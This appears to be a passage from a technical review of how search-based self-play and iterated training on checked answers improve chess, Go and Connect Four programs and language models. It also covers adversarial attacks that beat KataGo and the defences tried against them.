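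In Connect Four, Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of network size until the agents come within 10 Elo of a perfect solver. These agents run 300 search simulations per move, and their networks are far from perfect without search. When Neumann and Gros tested the networks on positions reached by random moves, large networks predicted the winner hardly better than small ones. Larger networks were better at predicting the best move but still fell far short of the solver. An agent can therefore play almost perfectly while its policy still depends on search, at least in positions that sensible players rarely reach.

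### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain these power laws by how often each position occurs. The nth most common position occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern known as Zipf's law that also describes word frequencies in ordinary text. The pattern appears in board games even when both players move at random, because a few opening positions branch into a vast number of later ones.

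Zipf's law may explain why returns diminish. Positions ranked 101 to 1,000 account for about as much play as those ranked 1,001 to 10,000. If a network learns positions in order of frequency, each equal gain in coverage requires ten times as many new positions as the last. Agents did make smaller errors on more common positions. This is surprising, because common positions come early in the game, and a conventional solver takes far longer to evaluate them than it does to evaluate the rarer positions near the end.

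Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the agents chose moves in rated games. This changed both the distribution of positions and the exponent for network size, which supports a link between the two. But the relationship wasn't the straight line that a similar theory of language models predicts, and they say a full theory is still missing.

In Oware and Checkers, strength rises with network size up to a point and then falls. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the fall isn't due to perfect play. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different matches end in the same few positions, which are among the most common in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated endings better than the smaller ones but openings worse. During training, the largest network first improved on openings and then got worse at them.

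The proposed explanation is that the value of an ending never changes, while the value of an opening shifts as the players improve. A large network has room to learn many endings, and in doing so it loses some of its accuracy on openings. The loss outweighs the gain, because search can easily handle endings without the network. But removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

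### More training or more search

A developer can make a program stronger by training it more or by letting it search longer during play. In Jones's Hex experiments, a program trained with ten times the compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Training happens once, but the program searches at every move. At Jones's rate, the extra training reduces total compute only if the program would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training compute on search over its lifetime.

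Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal computation per move, so agents with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Larger networks still won more, up to a size that depended on that computation budget. Beyond that size, the loss of simulations outweighed the benefit of a larger network.

The trade-off between training and answering computation seems similar for language models. Forethought estimates, partly from Jones's results, that using ten times more computation to answer often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives more recent figures in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model needed about 111,000 tokens (fragments of words) and a model with a tenth of its training compute needed 1.6 million.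 That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives the difference as 1.4. The saving in computation is probably smaller than 14-fold, since models with more training compute tend to be larger and use more computation per token. MIRI adds that longer reasoning can't make up for less training indefinitely.

Search can also help during training, both by supplying better targets and by choosing better moves, which lead to more useful positions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

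With only one step of lookahead in training and no search during play after training, the median score was 46.7%. A full search raised it to 68.5% when used only for the training targets and to 66.7% when used only to choose moves during training. Using search for both gave 90.3%, and searching after training as well added the remaining 9.7 points. About four fifths of the total benefit of search therefore came through training, and in most tasks the trained network could play nearly as well without further search.

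9×9 Go was an exception. A network trained with search but playing without it scored only 55.5% on a scale from an untrained network (0%) to full MuZero (100%). Full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level. If an untrained network wins almost no games against Pachi, a score of 55.5% corresponds to winning about 40%, and searching during play added about 230 Elo. Search during training didn't have to be deep, since looking only two moves ahead still produced a reasonably strong policy.

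### A chess program trained in two and a half days

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, ran the loop on a single machine with eight consumer graphics processors, at a rental cost of $43.20 for the final run. The program started from random weights and played 3.25 million games against itself, with about 100 billion search simulations in total. The network has 6.32 million parameters. Braun rated it in matches of 100 games against versions of the chess program Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on search:

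| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds 1,593 Elo in total, but the last tenfold increase in budget adds less than a tenth of that. The exact size of this last gain is uncertain, though the overall pattern of diminishing returns holds. Braun played two opponents at each budget and based the rating on the more evenly matched one; using only the weaker opponents would give a gain of 179 Elo. The longest search examined 16 positions in parallel, which speeds it up but slightly lowers its quality. Strong chess programs also draw often, which limits how far one can outscore another; in the hardest match, 56 of the 100 games were draws.

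Braun also trained a small student network, with about 470,000 parameters, on 20 million positions from the main program's games. The student reached 2,697 Elo with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000, roughly 400 below the full network at both budgets. Against the same version of Stockfish, the student scored 73% with 100,000 searches and the full network scored 67% with 1,000. The student therefore needed nearly a hundred times as many searches for similar strength.

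The smaller network is faster, but its speed makes up only part of the difference. An earlier student of about the same size trailed its teacher by 291 Elo when each made 64 searches. The student could make 186 searches in the time its teacher took to make 64, but it still trailed by 166 Elo. It needed 850 searches to match the teacher.

Deeper search in training doesn't always produce a better policy either. Braun tried a system that gave more search to positions where it predicted that a deep search would change the recommended move. The resulting targets agreed better with those of a deep search and used nearly the same average compute, but programs trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo weaker. This may be because many positions received very little search. Their targets were close to what the network already predicted, so the network learned almost nothing from them.

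### Plateaus below perfect play

No agent can improve beyond perfect play. The best Connect Four agents are already within 10 Elo of it, so more training rounds, larger networks and longer searches can add almost nothing. The small Hex networks, by contrast, levelled off because of their size, since larger networks trained in the same way reached higher ratings.

Braun's program also levelled off below perfect play. Near the end of the project, across 28 evaluations over about nine hours of further training, its average rating rose only 3 Elo from the first half to the second. The program was still roughly 400 Elo below the top of the scale for Stockfish 13, so much better play was possible. Search could still improve the final policy, since even 100 searches per move added about 800 Elo. In the equation for one round, the search advantage A was still large, but the retained share r had apparently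 fallen close to zero.

Braun successfully moved to a larger network earlier in the run, but a second expansion, which started from a copy of the old network's predictions, only matched the old network. That test was short, and starting from a copy may have kept the larger network close to the smaller one's way of playing. Braun lists deeper search during training, more fresh games and a larger store of past positions as other changes worth testing.

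Changes to the training method can raise a plateau without a larger network. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that Trudeau and Bowling produced stronger agents than plain AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go by starting some games from stored positions instead of the empty board.

All of these board-game programs except MuZero, which learns the rules for itself, searched with the exact rules, which few tasks outside games allow. Hamrick and colleagues let trained MuZero agents search with up to 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, on all their tasks except Go. The median score fell 4.7 points below that of the normal search, possibly because small errors in the learned model added up over long sequences of moves.

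Giving the agents an exact simulator instead helped by only about 2 points, since the search still relied on the network's own value estimates and policy. The same dependence appeared when the agents played unfamiliar mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Search with the exact simulator improved their play somewhat, but their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on those mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations per move.

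## What chess and Go networks keep of the search they learn from

Braun's chess program stopped improving even though searching only 100 positions per move still made it about 800 Elo stronger. Much larger projects have had similar results. Chess is a good game for studying why, because several research groups have rated their networks with and without search on roughly the same scale.

### Networks that copy Stockfish

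Stockfish, the engine that usually wins computer chess championships, searches huge numbers of positions and scores them with a small, fast neural network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a larger network can learn to replace. They took the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years to compute.

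They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a student network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This takes 20 to 30 passes through the network per turn, so it amounts to a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero:

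| Network | Policy alone | Scoring every legal move | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | – | 2,025 | 2,711 (Stockfish) |
| Student, 136 million | – | 2,259 | 2,711 (Stockfish) |
| Student, 270 million | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The largest student is 412 points weaker than its teacher, so it should score about 9% against it. AlphaZero and Leela learned from their own searches, yet a search of 400 simulations still adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 came from a much longer search, in a game that almost never ends in a draw. Scoring every legal move with the value estimate alone provides 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566. The middle column is therefore the fair comparison for the students, and Leela is 119 points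 ahead of the best student there.

Larger students play better, with diminishing returns. Between 9 and 136 million parameters, each doubling in size added about 60 Elo, and the next doubling added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, a student would need about ten more to match Stockfish, which would bring it to some 300 billion parameters. The 40-point gain has an error margin of about 20 points, so this estimate is rough. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether size alone would ever close the gap.

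Part of the gap is unrelated to search and comes from the students' inputs and training labels. The students are given only the current position, so they can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. The labels also count every forced win as 100%, so a student with several winning plans may switch between them and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the second problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the student's top five moves all looked certain to win.

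The same student has a rating of 2,895 from fast games against people on Lichess. This rating is not comparable with Stockfish's 2,711, since the student has not overtaken its teacher. The 2,299 comes from games against other programs, and the tournament scale is tied to it. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference of almost 600 points between the student's two ratings. People resign lost games, while programs play on, so the student can still spoil its win. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may have drifted apart. Programs may also punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, add that online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournament play, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games against people.

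The form of the training target also matters. A small network trained only to predict Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while one trained to predict a score for every move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference arises because scoring every move provides about 30 times as many labels for the same positions. Anthony and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect in Hex, where the full distribution of search visits was a better target than the chosen move.

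### A better student from the same games

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a 191-million-parameter transformer for Leela that processes each square of the board separately and adapts its connections between squares to the way pieces move. When it plays the move its policy ranks highest, it reaches a rating of 2,374. Monroe and colleagues tied the rating scale to the largest ChessBench student's rating of 2,299. Their network needs one pass per move and about a fifty-sixth of that student's computation.

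The training data came from a 2024 Leela run, in which a network of 100 million parameters played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues kept only the games played after the run had levelled off. The network they trained on these games became stronger than the one that had produced them. The run had therefore stalled even though its search results still contained enough information to train a better player.

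A rough guess from these numbers is that the new policy kept 14% of the strength that search added, although it had nearly twice as many parameters as the older network. This assumes that the older network was about as strong as the Leela network in the table above, in which case search added about 566 points and the new policy kept 82 of them. The error margins on the ratings alone widen the estimate to between 7% and 22%. The Hex apprentice of Anthony and colleagues kept far more and matched its teacher, but that teacher was a plain tree search without a network, and there was much less to learn from it.

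In early tests, Monroe and colleagues also trained students on games from different teachers. Some teachers used convolutional networks, the older design that AlphaZero used, and others used Chessformers. The students were almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the kind of network inside it. This is mostly good for the loop, since developers can replace the network halfway through and keep their games.

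### Look-ahead within a single pass

A network might imitate search by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves, or might also learn to work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's policy works out some future moves internally. They studied a 15-layer version on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. Each puzzle has one winning move, followed by a reply and then a second move by the first player.

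Jenner and colleagues' main test uses the fact that Leela stores separate numbers for every square of the board. They ran the network on a puzzle and, partway through, overwrote the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Overwriting the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the squares with no special role in the puzzle, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. They also used a simple classifier to read the follow-up move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

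The look-ahead doesn't go very deep. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced it as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but the signal at that distance is weak. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line of play at once, and that the depth varies greatly with the type of position. Leela's search can follow a forced line for much longer because it runs the network again at every step, while a single pass through 15 layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of small students without changing the number of parameters and found that puzzle accuracy stopped rising at 16 layers, which hints at a similar limit.

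### Winning moves that the last layers suppress

Policies also miss good moves for reasons other than limited depth. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) works out which move Leela's policy would choose if the network stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the middle or late layers rank the winning move first, but the full network chooses a different one. Some of the missed moves are immediate checkmates.

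Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such cases. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in most the policy plays a quiet, safe move instead. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described is still present, and in 97% of the cases Leela's value estimate is higher after the winning move than after the move it plays. When Sandmann and colleagues altered activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

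The search used in Leela's training does not prefer the safe moves in these puzzles, so the network did not learn its mistakes by copying the search faithfully. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The training targets would have been right if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network applies a preference for safety that works in most games to the rare ones where it fails.

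The final layer improves play in ordinary positions but loses some spectacular wins. A policy read out one layer early has a rating of 1,670, while the complete network reaches 2,268. With enough search, the full engine finds most of the lost wins again.

A newer Leela network has a similar lapse. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position where the network's policy gives 29% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 36% to a pawn capture. This is only one position, but a search one move deep would have found the mate. The researchers trace the error to the network overweighting defensive considerations around one pawn, which biases it towards a more cautious move.

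### Self-play without search

If a policy only narrowly misses many good moves, further training might recover them without another search. Miłosz and colleagues tried this with the released Chessformer network. They had it play against itself with one pass per move and used its own value estimates to judge whether each move had improved the position. They used no tree search in training or testing.

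After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to at most 94.9%. The best version gained about 17 Elo, with an error margin of 8, and part of that is probably luck, because it was the best of many settings. Miłosz and colleagues then looked at the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original policy had chosen a wrong move, and grouped them by the probability it had given the right one:

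| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share corrected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Training promoted right moves that the policy had already ranked near the top. In 71% of the errors, the right move had been the policy's second choice, and training recovered no right move that had ranked sixth or lower. The policy had too little coverage of those moves to learn them. The 5% threshold is not universal, since the run was short and the two models in the table were penalized for drifting from the original policy.

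That penalty kept the policy from collapsing. Without it, a single sequence of four opening moves accounted for 99.9% of the policy's play from the starting position, whereas about 22,000 different sequences made up 95% of the original policy's play. A collapsed policy can still win games, but it explores almost no alternatives.

Tree search is better at finding good moves that the policy neglects, because it examines the positions they lead to. On the puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, search moved nearly all its visits to moves the policy had passed over. Developers can strengthen this effect. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gives each trial move a minimum number of visits even if it looks bad at first. Wu (2020) introduced this rule in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* after noticing that search would drop good moves whose first evaluation was poor. KataGo then removes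 visits that turn out to be wasted from the training target, so the policy doesn't learn to copy them.

Puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, but it became 258 Elo weaker in actual games. Unlike most positions in games, puzzles always contain a winning tactic. On the ChessBench puzzles, the largest student solves 95.4% and AlphaZero with search solves 95.6%, yet AlphaZero is 171 Elo points stronger.

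### Where the gains of the past decade came from

Chess and Go engines kept improving for years after the first AlphaZero-style runs levelled off. Developers also changed a good deal besides the number of rounds, so the gains may not come from repeated rounds of search and training alone.

Leela's networks show how much depends on design. The following policies all play without search, and their ratings are tied to the same ChessBench student, though they come from separate tournaments:

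| Leela network | Parameters | Rating without search |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from earlier tournaments | 195 million | 2,096 |
| Transformer in the ChessBench comparison | 109 million | 2,292 |
| First Chessformer, 2024 | 243 million | 2,347 |
| Current Chessformer, 2026 | 191 million | 2,374 |

Ruoss and colleagues describe the second network as convolutional, but Sandmann and colleagues identify it as a transformer. The newest design is 278 points stronger than the convolutional network at almost the same size. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found with small networks that a better encoding of the squares' positions improved the policy's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 from doubling the network's size. In a later test with small networks, the current encoding added 83 Elo over the simplest one.

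Both Chessformer models were trained on stored games from earlier runs, without new rounds of self-play. Their gains therefore come from a new design and more training, which let them learn more from the old searches.

In its first phase of training, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, through better methods rather than more computation. Wu trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. One of Wu's changes addresses the shortage of game results for learning values. KataGo searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and records only those for training. It plays the rest quickly so that it can finish more games.

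Another change gets more information from each game by having the network also predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. If the network misjudges a corner, the error shows up in that corner, which locates the mistake more precisely than the game's result does. Wu also started with a small network and switched to a larger one three times during the run, each time after the larger network had caught up by training on the same data.

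*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's training had grown from 513 GPU-days to more than 15,000 by 2022. Its network had also doubled in depth, from 20 blocks to 40. Without search, the network plays at a level between a top-100 European player and a top professional. This progress took 29 times the original computation and a larger network, so it is weak evidence of what more rounds of the 2020 setup would have achieved.

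Stockfish also learns from an earlier version's output, but its developers improve its search directly as well. They trained the evaluation network in Stockfish 16 on position values from a version that relied on rules people had written. They also test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, many of them to the search, on thousands of processor cores. This work added about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

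Monroe and colleagues gained 105 to 112 Elo when they replaced the convolutional network in the full Leela engine with the Chessformer. This is much less than the 278 points between the two policies, because search corrects many of the weaker policy's mistakes and draws hide some of the remaining difference. With Chessformer networks, Leela won three tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

### How draws compress ratings

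Elo depends on the average score, and a draw counts as half a point for each side, so more draws shrink the Elo gap between two engines even if the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. Suppose one engine wins four games for every game it loses. If they never draw, it scores 80% and leads by 241 Elo. If half of the games are draws, it scores 65% and leads by 108. If 90% are draws, it scores 53% and leads by only 21.

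The Leela matches show the effect on a small scale. In 2,000 fast games, the Chessformer version won 846, lost 223 and drew 931, for a lead of 112 Elo. With four times as much thinking time, it won 779, lost 190 and drew 1,031. Its wins per loss rose from 3.8 to 4.1, but its measured lead fell to 105 Elo. The two leads are within each other's margin of error, but a smaller lead is what one would expect as play improves and more games end in draws.

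Testers reduce the problem by starting games from unbalanced positions and letting each engine play both sides. Even so, shrinking Elo gains at the top of chess are weak evidence that engines have stopped getting better at choosing moves. The gains may be shrinking because fewer opponents make losing mistakes. That explanation doesn't apply to Go, where almost every game has a winner.

### Weaknesses that self-play leaves in place

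Comparing players by rating also assumes that a stronger player is stronger against everyone. Wang and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly by training a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

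The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play well above human level. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary. It wins against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing the whole group while KataGo fails to defend it. The method also works against other Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

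More search reduces the problem but does not remove it. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. This is to be expected if the value estimates are at fault, because a longer search uses the same faulty estimates more often. The adversary steers the game towards positions that the training data missed.

KataGo's developer soon added hand-made ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In every case they then trained new adversaries:

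| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

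KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have trouble with large rings. The remaining defence was to replace this network with a different design. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength that used a transformer, but ring attacks beat it too.

Having ruled out the network design, the researchers think self-play is the most likely cause of KataGo's misjudgments. KataGo trains only against itself, so its opponent shares them. If neither side knows how to threaten a ring of stones, neither is punished for building one, and the games contain nothing that would correct the mistake. An idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that guarantee doesn't cover a real training run that never reaches the relevant positions.

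The arms race is more worrying for anyone who hopes that more rounds of training will fix such gaps. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, but the next adversary usually found another kind of ring. People see only minor differences between these rings, and the same defence works against all of them. KataGo trained on thousands of examples without learning the general idea, which an amateur picks up from a short explanation.

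The defences did make some attacks take more computation. Training a new adversary against the version from the arms race took slightly more than four times the computation when KataGo searched 1,024 positions instead of 256. But at 256 positions, the same adversary was winning over 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

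## Language models trained for several rounds on checked answers

Maths problems and exam questions often come with an answer key. A simple program can compare a language model's final answers with the key, so developers can run the loop for several rounds without a human judge. However, faulty reasoning still passes this check if it ends in the right answer.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Researchers still use two early versions of this loop as baselines: STaR, from 2022, and ReST-EM, from 2023. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran both on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in this form:

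1. Train a base model on about 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so that it learns to reason at length.
2. Let the current model attempt several thousand further problems that come with a final answer but no worked solution. STaR makes one attempt per problem and always takes the most likely next word. ReST-EM draws ten attempts at random.
3. Throw away every attempt with a wrong final answer.
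4. Train the base model again from its original state on the remaining attempts plus the 1,000 worked solutions, and go back to step 2 with the result.

Easy problems quickly dominate the training set. Suppose ReST-EM makes ten attempts at each of four problems:

| Problem | Chance that an attempt is right | Expected right attempts | Chance of at least one | Expected share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
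| A | 90% | 9 | almost 100% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 5 | 99.9% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 1 | 65% | 7% |
| D | 1% | 0.1 | 10% | under 1% |

Most of the examples come from A, which the model already solves nearly every time, while D has only a one-in-ten chance of appearing among them. STaR favors the easy problems even more because it makes a single attempt at each, which will probably succeed on A, might succeed on B, and will almost certainly fail on C and D. The next round starts with a model that has become better at A and B, so those problems again supply most of the examples. The model can learn to solve D only if practice on the other problems carries over.

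Zhong and colleagues found this imbalance on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Even their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 training questions. Random guessing among four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time, so on most of these questions the model probably tends to repeat one wrong answer.

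### What happens over five rounds

The table gives average accuracy for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MedQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HSIR is the method Zhong and colleagues propose.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR | 62.5% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

ReST-EM gained 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Judging by the size of its training sets, the share of attempts with the right answer rose from about 62% to 74%, so each new set differed less from the last.

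HSIR gets more training examples from hard problems by searching failed attempts for places where the model had written the right answer before changing it. It cuts the reasoning off there and has the model give its final answer immediately. For nearly 70% of the MedQA questions with no successful attempt, at least one failed attempt contained such a place. HSIR also removes repetitive solutions. In one round with the smallest model on MedQA, ReST-EM reached 41.6% accuracy. Recycling failed attempts alone raised this to 44.5%, removing repetitive solutions alone raised it to 42.7%, and doing both raised it to 45.3%.

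The recycled solutions don't always contain good reasoning. In an example that Zhong and colleagues print, the model's original solution gives D as a possible answer, then ends with C. The recycled version stops after D. A solution that considers several of four options will often include the right one, so HSIR may partly train models not to revise their first answers. Accuracy on new questions still rose, so the recycled solutions were useful training material.

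Zhong and colleagues then extended training to five rounds for the smallest model on MedQA. STaR and ReST-EM improved at first and then got worse. HSIR improved in every round, but by less each time, which the researchers interpret as a sign of an upper limit. They suspect that the two older methods overfit to easy problems. Each round retrains the original base model, so the decline can't come from damage that built up in one network, which suggests that the training data is the cause. The experiment covered only one small model on one task, and larger models may not follow the same pattern.

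Search could still improve on the policy's answers after HSIR's gains from training had shrunk. For the 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA, the third round added 1.3 points, and taking the majority answer from five attempts added another 3.7. Braun's chess program had levelled off in the same way. It still played better with search than without, and further training wasn't narrowing the gap.

### How much the repetition adds

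Three rounds of ReST-EM, with ten attempts per problem in each round, reached an average accuracy of 69.7%, a gain of 7.3 points. To test whether one longer search would do as well, Zhong and colleagues drew all 30 attempts per problem from the starting model and trained once, which gave 67.4%. A single round therefore accounts for 5.0 points of the gain, and repetition added the other 2.3.

The 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 also contribute a lot. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with solutions that the 3-billion-parameter model had written itself after seeing three examples, one round of ReST-EM on MedQA raised accuracy only from 48.7% to 49.8%, compared with 49.0% to 55.2% with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Both versions of the model started at nearly the same accuracy, so DeepSeek-R1's solutions helped the training in a way that starting accuracy doesn't measure, possibly by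 giving the model more varied ways of reasoning to sample from.

Once the loop is running, however, a model's own checked solutions can be about as useful for training as another model's. Zhong and colleagues' models averaged 70.5% accuracy when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all of the problems. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions to only about an eighth of the problems, three rounds of ReST-EM came within a point of that average, and HSIR slightly exceeded it.

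### Programs that solve ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, had language models write the rule as a Python program. Running the program on the example pairs shows whether it fits them, which is a fast and fairly reliable check on the rule.

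The SOAR system runs a much larger search than ReST-EM. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the more promising ones, given the faulty program's output each time. SOAR then chooses the final grid by a weighted vote, in which programs that fit more of the examples count for more. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 1% of the test puzzles with one program per puzzle and 14.3% with this search.

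Before it was trained on search results, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate levelled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. After one round of this training, it reached a much higher success rate with the same search. The rate was still much higher when Pourcel and colleagues compared the two versions at equal total computation.

SOAR gets training data even from puzzles it fails to solve. A program that produces the wrong grids correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose answers are those grids. Pourcel and colleagues relabel failed programs as solutions to such puzzles and add them to the training set. After training only on correct programs, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the training puzzles with 3,000 samples, up from 29.3%. Adding relabelled failures raised this to 36.5% when the selection included both the best and the worst programs, but a random selection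 reached only 32.4%. Relabelling keeps hard puzzles represented in the training set, but the model learns to solve puzzles defined by its own failures, which may be easier than the originals.

Training also gave the model's first attempts some of the benefit of repair. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.7% of the training puzzles with samples alone and 34.8% with repairs. After training on both tasks, it solved 39.8% with samples alone. The training data came from these same puzzles, so some of the improvement could be memorization.

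The test puzzles give a better idea of how far the skill carries over. In this table every model uses the full search. The first three columns of results come from models that had not yet trained on the test puzzles:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
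| 14 billion | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| 72 billion | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| 123 billion | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

Four of the five models gained far more from training on the pooled attempts than they had from training on their own. The pooled data also came from more rounds, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. But the smallest model's rise from 14.3% to 36.3% was not all self-improvement, since it also learned from models up to 17 times its size. The largest model gained from the pool too, so different models apparently find different solutions, some of which a model training alone would miss.

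Over four rounds on the training puzzles, success rates rose by 19 to 27 points, though progress slowed towards the end. Solutions to solved puzzles became more alike from round to round. For unsolved puzzles, variety dropped after the first round and then held steady. Pourcel and colleagues think low variety is a likely bottleneck, but they don't know whether the slowdown is a basic limit or a fault of the method. The two final rounds used the test puzzles without their answers and checked programs only against the example pairs.

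### Reasoning that resists compilation

In all of these experiments, the trained model still writes out its reasoning or its program before answering. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, could learn to answer directly. They kept an answer when repeated attempts agreed on it, or when it stayed the same after an irrelevant change to the question, rather than checking it against an answer key.

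In two of the tasks, the extra computation consisted of having the model rephrase the question before answering it:

| Task | Direct answer | With rephrasing | Direct answer after training | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 469% |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93% |

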